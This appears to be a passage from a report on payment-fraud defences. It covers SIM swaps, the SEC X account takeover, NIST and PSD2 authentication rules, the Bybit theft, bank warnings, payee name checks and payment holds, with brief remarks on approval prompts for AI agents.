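The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) call the phone's connection the secondary channel and require it to be separate from the channel used to log in. Both channels may end on the same device, provided the device does not leak information from one to the other without the user's participation. An AI agent with access to the user's texts could break this condition.

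Some invented figures show why independence matters. If criminals hold the passwords of 1 customer in 100 and, separately, control the phones of 1 in 100, they will have both for only about 1 in 10,000. If controlling the phone also lets them replace the password, they will have both for 1 in 100.

A text message goes to a phone number, however, and a number can be moved from one phone to another. The carrier links each number to one SIM card and delivers calls and texts to whichever phone contains that card. Customers lose and break phones, so the carrier's staff must be able to link a number to a new card. In a SIM swap, a criminal poses as the customer and asks the staff to do this. The victim's phone loses service and the criminal's phone receives the codes, even though the criminal has not touched the victim's phone or computer. The bank's code is therefore only as secure as the carrier's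 procedure for replacing SIM cards, which the bank does not control.

A SIM swap can defeat a callback too. If a small supplier's only number on file is the owner's mobile, a clerk who calls it after a swap will reach the criminal even though they followed the procedure correctly. Keeping a second contact for each supplier, on a different line, would reduce that risk.

### Fifty calls to five carriers

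Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University tested how carefully American carriers verify people who ask for a new SIM (*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, 2020). They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten each with AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon, and used each one for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. The assistants simulated a weak attacker who knew little more than the customer's name and phone number. When they could not answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or said they had forgotten.

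The assistants succeeded 39 times: in all 30 calls to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, six to Tracfone and three to US Mobile. At the three large carriers, 21 of the successful callers got through by naming recently dialled or received numbers and nine by giving details of the last payment. An outsider can influence both records without logging in to the account, so a correct answer does not show that the caller is the customer. At Tracfone and US Mobile, staff moved the number for the successful callers even though they had passed no check.

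Four of the carriers also used a PIN or password, which is a much better check, and always asked for it first. This made little difference, because a caller who failed it could move on to an easier question and needed to pass only one check. Some staff also helped callers, including an AT&T representative who told one caller whether guesses at a date were getting closer. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers put too much weight on convenience. The requests staff were approving are nearly always honest and come from people who want a faulty phone working again.

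The 78% success rate covers only Lee and colleagues' own attempts on prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of American mobile connections. According to their website, Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the US telecoms regulator, cited the study as finding that "four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States are successful", which is a broader claim than the study supports. The researchers also tried one monthly-contract account at each of the three large carriers and found tentative signs of stronger checks. They regard their figure as a lower bound on what attackers could have achieved, because real criminals can often buy personal data and are free to improvise. T-Mobile told them in January 2020 that it had since stopped using call logs to identify customers.

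The researchers then examined 145 websites that offered login codes by text message to see what a criminal could do with a stolen number. On 17 of them, someone who controlled the phone number could take over an account without knowing the password, because the site used text messages both to reset forgotten passwords and to send login codes. The account's two protections, the password and the code, therefore depended on the same number. Thirteen of the 17 sites recommended this arrangement or made it the default.

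Another ten sites recommended a secure method but suggested a weaker backup, such as text messages or personal questions. An attacker can choose the backup, so the stronger method does not protect an account that has both.

### How criminals took over the SEC's X account

On January 9, 2024, criminals used a SIM swap to take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They did not ask anyone to approve a payment, but official records document each step, including what happened at the phone shop.

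According to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*, Eric Council Jr. went to an AT&T store in Huntsville, Alabama, with a fake identity card. He posed as the person whose phone line was linked to the SEC's X account and gave a false reason for needing a new SIM card. He put the card in a new iPhone, received the codes for resetting the account's password, and passed them to the other members of the group. He was paid about $50,000, and in May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

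At 4:11 that afternoon, the group falsely announced from the SEC's account that the commission had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. Fifteen minutes later, the SEC (2024) posted a warning from the account of its chair, Gary Gensler. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

Anyone who doubted the announcement could have checked the SEC's website, where it publishes its decisions first. Gensler said afterwards that the SEC's social media posts only amplify what is already there. But the claim was easy to believe because people were expecting a decision. The SEC did approve such funds the next day.

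The SEC stressed that the criminals had reached the phone number through the carrier, not through the SEC's own systems. X also said that nobody had breached its systems, The Record reported. Both statements appear to be accurate. A shop employee in Alabama made the decision that let a stranger speak for the SEC. The employee presumably saw an ordinary customer with an identity card, since a request for a SIM card doesn't show what else the number controls.

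The SEC had also left the account without multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. X had switched it off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble getting into the account, and the staff did not turn it back on until after the attack. Axios' *SEC says "SIM swap" attack behind recent social media hack* (2024) notes that the request followed X's decision to charge for login codes sent by text.

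*The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2024) attributes the takeover to this missing protection. Restoring it with an authenticator app, which generates codes on the phone itself, would have kept the criminals out even after they reset the password, but a code sent by text would have arrived on Council's new iPhone along with the reset codes. The SEC has not said which method it used before July 2023.

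Linking a phone number to the account had made it less secure. X would reset the password for whoever held the number, so a criminal could get in by stealing either the password or the number. In the invented figures above, that exposes about 2 accounts in 100, compared with 1 in 100 for a password alone.

### Changing the number on file

A criminal can get a bank's codes without deceiving the phone carrier by having the bank send them to a different number. Finextra's *Banking Trojan hijacks out-of-band SMS security* describes an older case found by the security company Trusteer. Malicious software called SpyEye stole customers' online banking details and then tried to change the phone number on their accounts. As a safeguard, the bank first texted a confirmation code to the existing number. The software showed the customer a fake page about a new security system and asked her to enter the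 code to register. Once she did, the bank sent all later payment codes to the criminals.

In that case the bank asked the right person on the right phone, but she did not know what she was confirming. Pat Carroll, founder of the security firm ValidSoft, suggested in a comment on the article that the bank should phone the customer and read the requested change back to her. Codes shown with the details of a payment work on the same principle.

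The fraudster who targeted Baltimore also began by changing whom the city would contact. In each of these cases, the criminal got round a check by replacing the phone or person it relied on. A second channel helps only if someone who controls the first cannot reach it, including through any way of resetting or re-registering it. An attacker can reach the phone channel or get round it through a "forgotten password" link, the bank's form for updating a phone number, or the carrier's shop counter.

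For each check in its payment approvals, a company should find out who can change the phone number or device involved and what proof they must give. If a manager approves payments on a phone, but the help desk will register a new phone for anyone who writes from the manager's email address, a criminal with access to that mailbox can register their own phone and approve payments.

NIST treats changing a phone number like adding any other login method. The user must first pass a login check at least as strong as the one the new method will provide, or the strongest the account currently supports if that is weaker. The service must then notify the user through a channel not involved in the change. To recover an account with two-factor protection, a user must enter two recovery codes obtained by different methods, enter one code and use a login method they still have, or repeat the original identity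 check, so a single emailed code is not enough.

The guidelines also forbid sending out-of-band codes by email, partly because a criminal may need only a password to read them. The same risk can apply when a finance department confirms payments by email.

Strict recovery rules inconvenience honest people, most of whom really have lost a phone. NIST accepts that recovery may take longer than an ordinary login. Lee and colleagues suggested that after a caller fails a check, carriers could wait 24 hours before moving the number and notify the customer in the meantime. A day without a phone is a hardship, but a company can usually wait a day before a new device starts approving its payments.

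### New rules for carriers and for phone codes

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, adopted rules against SIM swaps in November 2023 and cited the Princeton study more than 50 times. The rules require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request (FCC, 2023). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), carriers may no longer rely on recent payments or call records, the two checks that failed at the large carriers. Codes sent by text remain acceptable, though the FCC advises using them only alongside other methods.

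Another rule addresses the staff who gave callers hints. Employees who take customers' calls must not be able to see account data until the caller has passed authentication, according to the National Law Review. Carriers must also keep records of SIM change requests, and how they checked them, for at least three years.

In July 2024, at the request of three industry associations, the FCC postponed the deadline for carriers to comply with all its rules on SIM swapping and port-out fraud. Carriers would not have to comply until the White House budget office had reviewed the rules' paperwork requirements and the FCC had announced a new date, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024).

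T-Mobile says that successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). The company's figure can include only the swaps it knows about.

People appear to report SIM swaps to the FBI far less often than BEC. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that SIM swapping accounted for 10% of reports among the five leading cyber threats in the FBI's 2025 data, and ransomware for 36%. The FBI received just over 3,600 ransomware complaints, which implies roughly 1,000 for SIM swapping, compared with almost 25,000 for BEC. The SIM-swapping figure is probably an undercount, since a victim who finds an empty bank account may report the theft without knowing how the criminal received the code.

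NIST still permits codes sent by text or phone call, but they are the only login method it classes as "restricted". A service that uses them must warn users of the risk, offer at least one unrestricted alternative and have a plan for when NIST stops accepting them. It should also check for signs of a recent SIM change before sending a code. Lee and colleagues note that NIST declared texted codes deprecated in a 2016 draft of its guidelines, then softened this to "restricted" a year later.

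An authenticator app doesn't depend on the carrier, but a user can still type the app's code into a fake website, which passes it to the real one. NIST therefore reserves the term "phishing-resistant" for cryptographic methods. With one common type, the user's device holds a separate secret for each website and selects it by the site's verified address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use elsewhere. This makes logins much safer, but it would not have helped at Arup, where the right person authorised the transfers.

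### Prompts repeated until someone accepts

Some services replaced codes with a prompt on the user's phone to approve or deny each login. This is quicker than typing six digits, but a criminal with a stolen password can exploit it without gaining control of the phone. Each login attempt produces a new prompt, and the criminal needs the user to accept only one. NIST calls this an "authentication fatigue" attack and says that people may approve a request just to stop the annoyance.

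One version of the prompt displayed a number and asked the user to check that it matched the one on the login page before approving. NIST no longer accepts this method, because users could approve without comparing the numbers. It now requires the user to transfer information from one device to the other. In the version usually called number matching, the login page displays a number and the user types it into the phone. Someone who isn't trying to log in has no number to type, so it is much harder to approve a login by accident or out of impatience.

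NIST does not accept picking the number from a short list, since a user could guess. With three choices, a random tap would let the criminal in a third of the time. NIST also advises services to limit how many prompts they send after the last successful login.

The reasoning behind number matching is strong, though NIST does not give figures for how many takeovers it prevents. A criminal can still defeat it by phoning the user, posing as technical support, and reading out the number on the criminal's own login page for the user to enter. NIST does not count number matching as phishing-resistant, for the same reason that it distrusts typed codes.

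AI agents' approval prompts look much like these login prompts, and people may accept them for the same reason, to make them stop. But number matching would help less with agents. A fraudulent login prompt arrives when the user has not tried to log in, whereas an agent's prompts usually come from a task the user started, so the number would be on the screen for them to copy. Typing it would show that the user was present, but not that they had read the request.

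For payments, the approver could instead have to type something the agent did not supply, such as the last four digits of the supplier's account from a statement the supplier confirmed by phone. If the agent picked up a criminal's account number from an email, the digits would not match.

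## Approvers who saw the wrong payment: a bank experiment and the Bybit theft

An approver who must type in digits from a confirmed statement has to look at the account number. Most payment systems only display the number, so the approver has to notice if it is wrong. In an Australian experiment, a large share of bank customers didn't notice, even though their phones showed the account number the payment would actually go to.

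### The account number in the text message

By 2007 many banks were texting their customers a separate code for each online payment. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes the steps. The customer types the payment into a computer, which sends it to the bank. The bank texts the customer a code and the payment details it received, including the destination account. If the details are right, the customer types the code into the computer and the bank makes the payment.

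The text message protects against malicious software on the customer's computer. Such software can replace the account number on its way to the bank while the screen still shows the number the customer typed. It can't reach the text message, which travels over the mobile network, so the phone shows the criminal's account number. Unless someone has swapped the SIM, the message accurately shows the payment the bank is about to make, and the customer can catch the change by reading it.

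AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested whether this protection works in practice in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (2008). According to *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), a release from Queensland University of Technology, they built a simulated online bank and had participants act as customers, using texted codes to make payments. They altered some of the destination account numbers, as malicious software would, changing five or more digits in an "obvious" attack and only one in a "stealthy" attack.

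The obvious attack, which the later paper describes as a change to half the digits in the account number, succeeded 21% of the time. When only one of the eight digits differed, 61% of attacks succeeded.

I would not use 21% as an estimate for real banking. The release does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how precise these percentages are. The participants were role-playing with none of their own money at stake, and may have been more careless than real customers. But they probably also saw far more altered payments than real customers do, and a customer who has checked account numbers for five years without finding a wrong one has little reason to check the next one carefully.

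The difference between the two attacks is more informative, because both took place in the same simulated bank. Many participants seem to have looked at part of the account number, or glanced over all of it, and accepted it when it looked about right. That is enough to catch a completely different account but not a single changed digit. If participants had ignored the number altogether, they should have missed both kinds of change equally often.

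Criminals can seldom obtain an account whose number differs from the supplier's by one digit, which is presumably why Alzomai and colleagues call the half-changed number the realistic attack. International account numbers make getting such a close match more difficult because they include two check digits calculated from the rest, so changing any single digit makes the number invalid. But they can be 30 characters or longer, and the 2010 paper predicts that people will find them even harder to compare.

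The code shows only that somebody copied it, which a customer can do without looking at the account number two lines above. The bank still treats it as evidence that the customer read the message and agreed to the payment. Alzomai and colleagues point out that banks normally hold customers responsible for any payment confirmed this way, and argue that this is unreasonable if a significant proportion of customers can't use the method correctly.

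They also expected that repeating the comparison for every payment would make people apathetic. A home customer might make only a few transfers a week, but a manager releasing supplier payments may have to compare forty account numbers in a morning, nearly all of them correct.

### Having software compare the numbers

Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the customer's phone make the comparison instead of the customer. The customer photographs the payment page on the computer screen, and software on the phone turns the photograph into text and compares it with the details in the bank's message. If malicious software has changed the payment on its way to the bank, the two versions differ and the phone warns the customer. A criminal would need to control the computer and the phone at the same time to defeat the check.

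The weak point in 2010 was the photography. Twelve people made 60 attempts with an iPhone 3GS, and the software read the payment correctly in 49 of them, or about 82%. People learn to ignore warnings from a check that fails almost one time in five for innocent reasons. Modern phones read text far better, so this is now a minor objection.

Another system of the time, made by Cronto, avoided the problem by having the bank show the payment details as an encrypted image, which the customer's phone decoded and displayed. Malicious software on the computer couldn't alter the details on the phone, but the customer still had to read them.

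A company can check payments against the supplier bank details it keeps on file, which are better than a photograph for comparison. Software can compare every character of the account details, as carefully for the fortieth payment as for the first, and show the manager only the payments that differ. Baltimore's payments would have passed this check because the criminal's account was already in the city's records. With automatic comparison, the risk lies in the records, so that is where a callback belongs. Records also need an approver's attention far less often than payments do.

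### What the approval code is tied to

European law requires banks to tie each approval code to a particular payment. Under the EU's second payment services directive, known as PSD2, banks must use strong customer authentication, a form of multi-factor authentication, for most electronic payments. For payments made at a distance, an additional rule called dynamic linking applies. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's technical standards, sets out four requirements:

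1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The code the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Suppose a clerk approves a payment of €48,200 to Harlow Paper and receives a code. If a criminal intercepts the payment and substitutes another account, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank refuses to pay. The criminal also can't reuse the code for a second payment to someone else. A plain login code prevents neither attack, because it confirms who the user is but isn't tied to the payment they approved.

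If malicious software changes the account before the bank creates the code, the code will be valid for a payment to the criminal. The clerk's only protection is then the display, as it was for the customers in Queensland. The standards therefore also require banks to protect the confidentiality, authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees, from when the bank generates the code until the payer uses it.

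None of the four requirements obliges the payer to compare anything. A bank can make the payer aware of an account number by displaying it, and the experiment suggests that this may achieve little.

When one approval covers a batch of payments to several suppliers, the rule requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this does not tie the code to each supplier's share, so someone could move €10,000 from one listed supplier to another without changing the total or the list. A bank can choose to bind the code to every line of the file, and companies that pay in batches have reason to ask whether theirs does. Batches are also harder for the approver to check, since a screen that shows a total and "38 payments" does not show the 38 account numbers.

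### Which fraud remained in Europe

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) collect fraud data from banks across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts total fraud at €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. That is about 0.002% of the value of all payments, a rate that barely changed between 2022 and 2024.

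EBA (2025) credits strong authentication with helping to reduce fraud, based on a comparison of payments that went through it with payments that did not. The data begin in 2022, after the requirement took effect, so they can't show how fraud changed when it was introduced.

Within the area, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it in 2024. They had three times the rate by value where the seller's bank was outside the area. Card payments to recipients outside the area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication, had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones. Much of that gap may have other causes, since foreign sellers differ from domestic ones in many ways. The comparison within the area is fairer, though banks still choose which payments to exempt from strong authentication.

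Bank transfers, which companies use for most large payments, show the opposite pattern, with a higher fraud rate for transfers that used strong authentication than for those that didn't. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that banks exempt. Many are between the same customer's accounts, and others go through secured corporate payment systems, where the fraud rate is around 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all transfers. This explanation is sensible, and it means we can learn little from the transfer figures about how much fraud strong authentication prevents.

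Transfer fraud rose by 24% from 2023 to 2024, to €2.5 billion. Cases in which a criminal manipulated the payer into making the payment rose from 65% of that total to 74%. These figures imply that all of the growth was in payments the account holder made, which rose from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other transfer fraud fell from roughly €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

One of the remaining categories, payment orders that a criminal modified, makes up only 1% or 2% of transfer fraud. This is the attack AlZomai's team simulated. Dynamic linking may partly explain the low share. Criminals may also have found it easier to telephone customers than to infect their computers, and we can't separate the two explanations with this data.

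Dynamic linking has no effect on business email compromise. If the clerk enters bank details from a forged email, the bank shows the account the clerk typed and issues a code valid only for that payment. The transfer to the criminal therefore meets all four requirements.

Under one exemption, a customer can use strong authentication once to add someone to a list of trusted payees, and the bank may then let payments to that person through without it. A criminal who gets onto the list can receive repeated payments after a single approval, a problem similar to the one Baltimore's finance staff faced. The EBA and ECB found a higher fraud rate for these transfers than for transfers overall.

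Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024. Their share was above 80% in most countries, but in Austria banks and other payment providers bore about 40% of the losses. The EBA and ECB suggest that one reason customers bear so much may be a tendency to treat every payment that passed strong authentication as one the customer authorised. They note that legal opinion has moved away from this assumption. Alzomai and colleagues raised much the same objection in 2010, arguing that a correctly entered code is weak evidence of what its owner meant to do.

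The EU is replacing these rules. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted its position on a new directive and regulation on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The regulation's measures, which include action against criminals who pose as a customer's bank, will apply 18 to 21 months after official publication, according to *Ue*, a report by the Italian newswire Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. They will therefore not apply before spring 2028.

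### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, criminals stole about $1.5 billion worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required a strict form of dual approval to move the money, and the approvers followed the procedure.

The ether was in a multi-signature wallet, a program on the blockchain that releases funds only after a set number of authorised people have signed the same transaction. Each signer holds a separate secret key. A signature is a number calculated from that key and the exact contents of the transaction, so it is not valid for any other transaction. The wallet therefore tied each approval to a specific transaction at least as strictly as European dynamic linking does.

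Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from this storage wallet to one they used for daily business. They prepared and signed it through a website run by Safe, the company behind the wallet software. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, wrote shortly after the theft that everyone had seen the correct destination address on the genuine Safe website. But they were signing an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. Once enough of them had signed, the criminals controlled the wallet and emptied it.

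Sygnia and Verichains, two security firms Bybit hired to investigate, found that someone had altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. When Bybit's signers went to sign a transaction from its wallet, the altered code substituted the criminals' instruction but still showed the expected transfer on the screen. Safe later said that the criminals had got in through one of its developers' computers. The criminals restored the original code within minutes of the theft, so anyone who checked the website afterward would have found nothing unusual. The investigators recovered the altered version from copies that the signers' browsers had saved.

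The transaction Zhou signed was different from the one shown on his screen, so neither a callback nor a check of the web address would have exposed the deception. The address was genuine, and if colleagues had phoned Zhou, he would have truthfully confirmed that he wanted the transfer. Everyone involved was who they seemed to be and wanted the same legitimate payment.

### Why another signature would not have helped

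Extra approvers help when their errors are independent, which they were not in Baltimore. In Queensland, people comparing an altered account number with the right one missed a one-digit change 61% of the time. If three people each missed it at that rate and their errors were independent, all three would miss it about 23% of the time. For the larger change, which each would miss 21% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. Real colleagues would do worse, because people check less carefully when they know others are checking too, but the extra readers would still catch some of the changes.

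The signers' errors at Bybit all came from the same altered code, which produced the page where each of them read the transaction. A signer who compared the address on that page character by character would have found it correct, so even ten careful signers would have approved the theft.

Bybit's separate keys protected it against one stolen key or one dishonest employee, as any dual approval would. But all the signers relied on one supplier's website to know what they were signing, so Safe's developer was in practice part of Bybit's approval process, despite having no authority over its money.

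Bybit's signers had another source of information. They kept their keys on small hardware devices, which received the actual transaction and required confirmation before signing it. The altered website couldn't change what those devices displayed. By most accounts, though, the devices could show this kind of transaction only as technical data that few people could interpret, and users of such wallets were accustomed to confirming it without reading it.

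A second approver adds more when they see the payment by a different route. One of the Bybit signers could have opened the transaction on another computer, in software from another supplier, and had it translated into plain words. That would have shown a change to the wallet's program instead of the transfer everyone expected. Similarly, a manager in an ordinary company can release payments on the bank's own system rather than in the accounting software that produced them. The bank's system shows what the bank received, so the manager has a chance of noticing if something altered the file on the way.

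A fixed rule could also have stopped the theft without anyone having to read the transaction. A wallet used only for storage has little need to replace its own program, so Bybit could have required a separate procedure, with a delay of several days, for that change.

### A true display that a person can check

Engineers call a screen a trusted display if its text comes from the transaction that will be executed and the requester can't alter that text. The text message in Queensland came close, because the bank wrote it from the payment it had received and the malicious software could not change it. Bybit's signers looked mostly at a screen that had neither property.

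The customers in Queensland lost their imaginary money even though the display was accurate, because an accurate display helps only someone who can check it. Most of them missed a single wrong digit among eight. The hardware devices at Bybit were even harder to check. A company therefore needs to ask where the text on any approval screen comes from and whether a tired manager could tell a bad payment from a good one by reading it.

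Making an approval display more accurate can easily make it less readable, and vice versa. A display of the complete instruction, with every field and code, is likely to be accurate, but almost nobody will read it. A short, plain sentence is easy to read, but a program has to write it, and whoever controls that program decides what the approver believes. Approval prompts for AI agents involve the same tradeoff, which developers are partly trying to avoid with the approval cards they now build.

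For a supplier payment, both needs can be met at modest cost. The bank or payment system, never the requester, should write the text the approver sees, using the instruction it will carry out. It should also check the account against the company's confirmed records and display the result, such as "This account has never been paid before" or "Account changed on February 19; no callback recorded". A manager can read a message like that more reliably than they can spot one wrong digit in a long account number.

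## Warnings, name checks and delays: what stops a deceived payer

An approver who already believes a request may click past a message such as "Account changed on February 19; no callback recorded," even though the information is useful. Banks have tried to stop deceived payers by showing warnings, comparing the payee's name with the name on the account, and holding suspicious payments. If the money has already gone, they ask the receiving bank to freeze it.

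### Eight versions of a bank app

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023, *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*) tested warnings and buttons in a simulated banking app. Fraud is so rare that a trial in a real app might have needed many millions of payments. They recruited 15,888 British adults online, of whom 8,958 completed all three payment tasks. The body that sets Britain's open banking standards commissioned and funded the study.

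Each participant decided whether to pay or cancel in three scenarios: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One scenario, chosen at random, was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. Participants earned a small bonus that depended on their choices.

The standard app showed warnings like those British banks already used. The other seven versions combined up to three changes:

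- **Behavioural messages** pointed out how much money the payer could lose, or appealed to social norms.
- **Extra buttons** let the payer cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank.
- **Risk-based warnings** appeared mainly on payments that the app classed as risky after asking some further questions.

| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
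| Standard | 22% | 57% |
| Standard + messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard + buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard + messages + buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Risk-based | 23% | 65% |
| Risk-based + messages | 22% | 67% |
| Risk-based + buttons | 4% | 50% |
| Risk-based + messages + buttons | 6% | 49% |

Adding the buttons to the standard app cut fraud by more than half, but people also cancelled many more legitimate payments. Risk-based warnings alone had no significant effect on fraud, but they raised legitimate payments by eight points, perhaps because people no longer saw needless warnings. Together, the two changes cut fraudulent payments from 22% to 4%, while legitimate payments fell from 57% to 50%. The combination probably reduced fraud because the warning showed people which payment to doubt and the buttons made it easy to act on that doubt.

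The pattern held for all three frauds. The fake laptop seller fooled 33% of people using the standard app and 5% of those using the best version. For the kitchen invoice, the closest of the three to business email compromise, the figures were 16% and 3%.

Akesson and colleagues tested the buttons as a set, so we can't tell whether cancelling, postponing or calling the bank mattered most. Still, approval prompts for AI agents often offer only "allow" and "refuse", and a third button that holds the action while the approver checks something would be easy to add.

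### Why a real bank would not reach 4%

One in three payments was fraudulent, and the instructions told participants that some might not be legitimate. People using the standard app turned down 43% of the genuine payments, a rate no finance department could sustain. Akesson and colleagues think this suspicion made the interventions look more harmful to legitimate payments than they would be in practice. It probably also helped people in every group spot the fraud.

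Unlike any bank, the researchers knew which request was fraudulent, so the risk-based app never missed a fraud. For some participants it classified every payment correctly, and for others it also raised false alarms on genuine payments. The false alarms reduced legitimate payments by about three percentage points and made no difference to fraud. Missed frauds would matter more. If a bank flagged only half of all frauds, and the rest succeeded as often as in the standard app, 13% of frauds would succeed instead of 4%.

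The stakes were also tiny, since £1,000 in the experiment was worth £1 in real money and nobody could end up owing money. Participants only had documents to read, whereas a real fraudster can phone the payer, explain the warning away and urge them to continue.

About 44% of the people recruited did not finish. The eight groups ended up almost equal in size, with 1,105 to 1,147 people each, so dropout rates were probably similar across the versions of the app.

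### Whether warnings wear off

When the fraudulent request came first, behavioural messages cut the share of participants who paid it from 27% to 19%, but they made no difference when it came third. Akesson and colleagues conclude that participants became desensitised to the messages.

Another possible explanation is that the messages kept working equally well, while people using the standard app became wary enough not to need them. Among people who saw the messages, the share who fell for the fraud was 19% when it came first, 17% when it came second and 18% when it came third. Among people using the standard app, the share fell from 27% to 18%.

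The buttons kept most of their effect. With risk-based warnings and buttons, 5% of people made the fraudulent payment when it came first and 1% when it came third. But three payments, averaging seven minutes each, cannot show how someone would respond to the same warning after seeing it every day for a year.

*Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, a report commissioned by Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, suggests reserving warnings for risky payments so that people do not dismiss them out of habit. People who approve AI agents' actions all day fall into the same habit.

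### Comparing the name with the account

A name check gives the payer a fact about the account instead of general advice. Banks have traditionally sent transfers by account number alone, so a payment marked "Harlow Paper" would reach whoever held the account. Britain now has a check called Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one, Verification of Payee, since October 9, 2025. Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* describes how the European version works. The payer gives their bank the payee's name and account number, and the bank passes both to the payee's bank. That bank compares the name with its record of the account holder and replies that it is a match, a close match or no match, or that it can't verify the name. The payer sees the result before authorising the payment and can go ahead whatever the result.

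The result of a name check comes from the bank that holds the account, so a criminal can't change it by taking over a supplier's mailbox or adding a false contact to a customer's files. A name check before Baltimore's first payment would probably have saved the city $803,384. If an AI agent submits the payment, the company should make sure the result reaches the human approver as well as the agent.

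The checks are now routine. More than 320 British organisations offer them, covering over 99% of transfers through Faster Payments, the country's near-instant payment system (Payment Systems Regulator, *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*). Customers' payments trigger over two million checks a day. By April 2026, 2,768 payment providers had joined the European scheme, according to its operator, the European Payments Council (EPC, 2026).

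Innocent mismatches are common. In Luxembourg, early feedback collected by the bankers' association ABBL showed a full match in 60% of checks, a close match in 19%, no match in 14% and no answer in 7%. In France, 80% of 180 million checks in the first month gave a full or partial match, according to Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee*.

If 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent (an invented but fairly generous figure) and 14% of all checks find no match, payers will see about 1,400 mismatches for every fraud, even if every fraud produces one. Most will come from causes such as trading names and misspellings, and people will learn to ignore them. A company can avoid many of these mismatches by correcting the names in its supplier file once, so that a later mismatch is unusual enough to justify stopping the payment.

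Payers seem to notice the results. In a February 2026 survey described in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of Latvians had seen the check, and half of those said such services had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. That is about a third of the population after less than five months, so most of these transfers were presumably mistakes rather than fraud.

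It is hard to say how much fraud name checks prevent, because nobody can observe the scams that would have happened without them. According to the regulatory news service Vixio, the British regulator concluded after the first phase that the checks had reduced misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in scams, but would not be enough alone. UK Finance's figures for 2025 offer some indirect support: invoice and mandate scams fell to their lowest level in several years, while malicious payee fraud grew. Name checks should have roughly that effect, because they catch a stranger's account but not a dishonest seller's own. But British banks introduced many other measures in the same years.

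The French figures cannot settle the question yet because they cover a period before French banks introduced the check. Fraud in which criminals manipulate the payer rose 37% to €245 million in the first half of 2025, according to the Banque de France (2026).

### How fraudsters adapt to name checks

A name check shows only what the account holder is called. A criminal who holds an account in the name of a company called Harlow Paper will pass it, even if that company has never sold any paper. There seem to be no public figures on how often criminals use accounts in matching names. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Flags Extra Payment Checks as AI Aids Impersonators* (2026), the sending bank has two things to verify when a supplier's account changes, and the name on the new account is only one of them. A callback can establish whether the supplier asked for the change, which a name check cannot.

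A fraudster can also give the payer an innocent reason for a mismatch before it appears. Staff should treat any such explanation as part of the request they are checking, and confirm it with the supplier by phone.

Other criminals send stolen money to accounts at smaller institutions because they know large British banks have stronger protections, according to the Payments Association's *A year of liability*. Payments to other countries may not go through the check at all. The EPC has consulted on extending its scheme to other European currencies and countries, but the new version is not due until November 2027.

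French fraudsters responded in a similar way to a different control. According to the Banque de France, they started calling from ordinary mobile numbers and through messaging apps after phone companies began authenticating caller numbers, which made it harder to imitate a bank's number. Apparently, they still found enough people who believed them without seeing a bank's number.

### Holding a suspicious payment

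A hold delays the payment while somebody checks it, and gives the payer some time away from the fraudster. Holds became more common in Britain around the time that new rules, in force since October 2024, made banks repay most victims. The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to study the rules' effects, and the resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes what banks and payment firms did.

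Most of the firms improved their monitoring of payments, and many added targeted warnings or specialist teams. These teams speak directly to customers to persuade them that they are being deceived, which banks call "breaking the spell". One firm introduced a system to hold and release riskier payments, along with new machine-learning models and clearer name-check messages. It reported losses about 50% below its own forecast, despite strong growth in payments. It made all these changes together, so the holds may explain only part of the difference.

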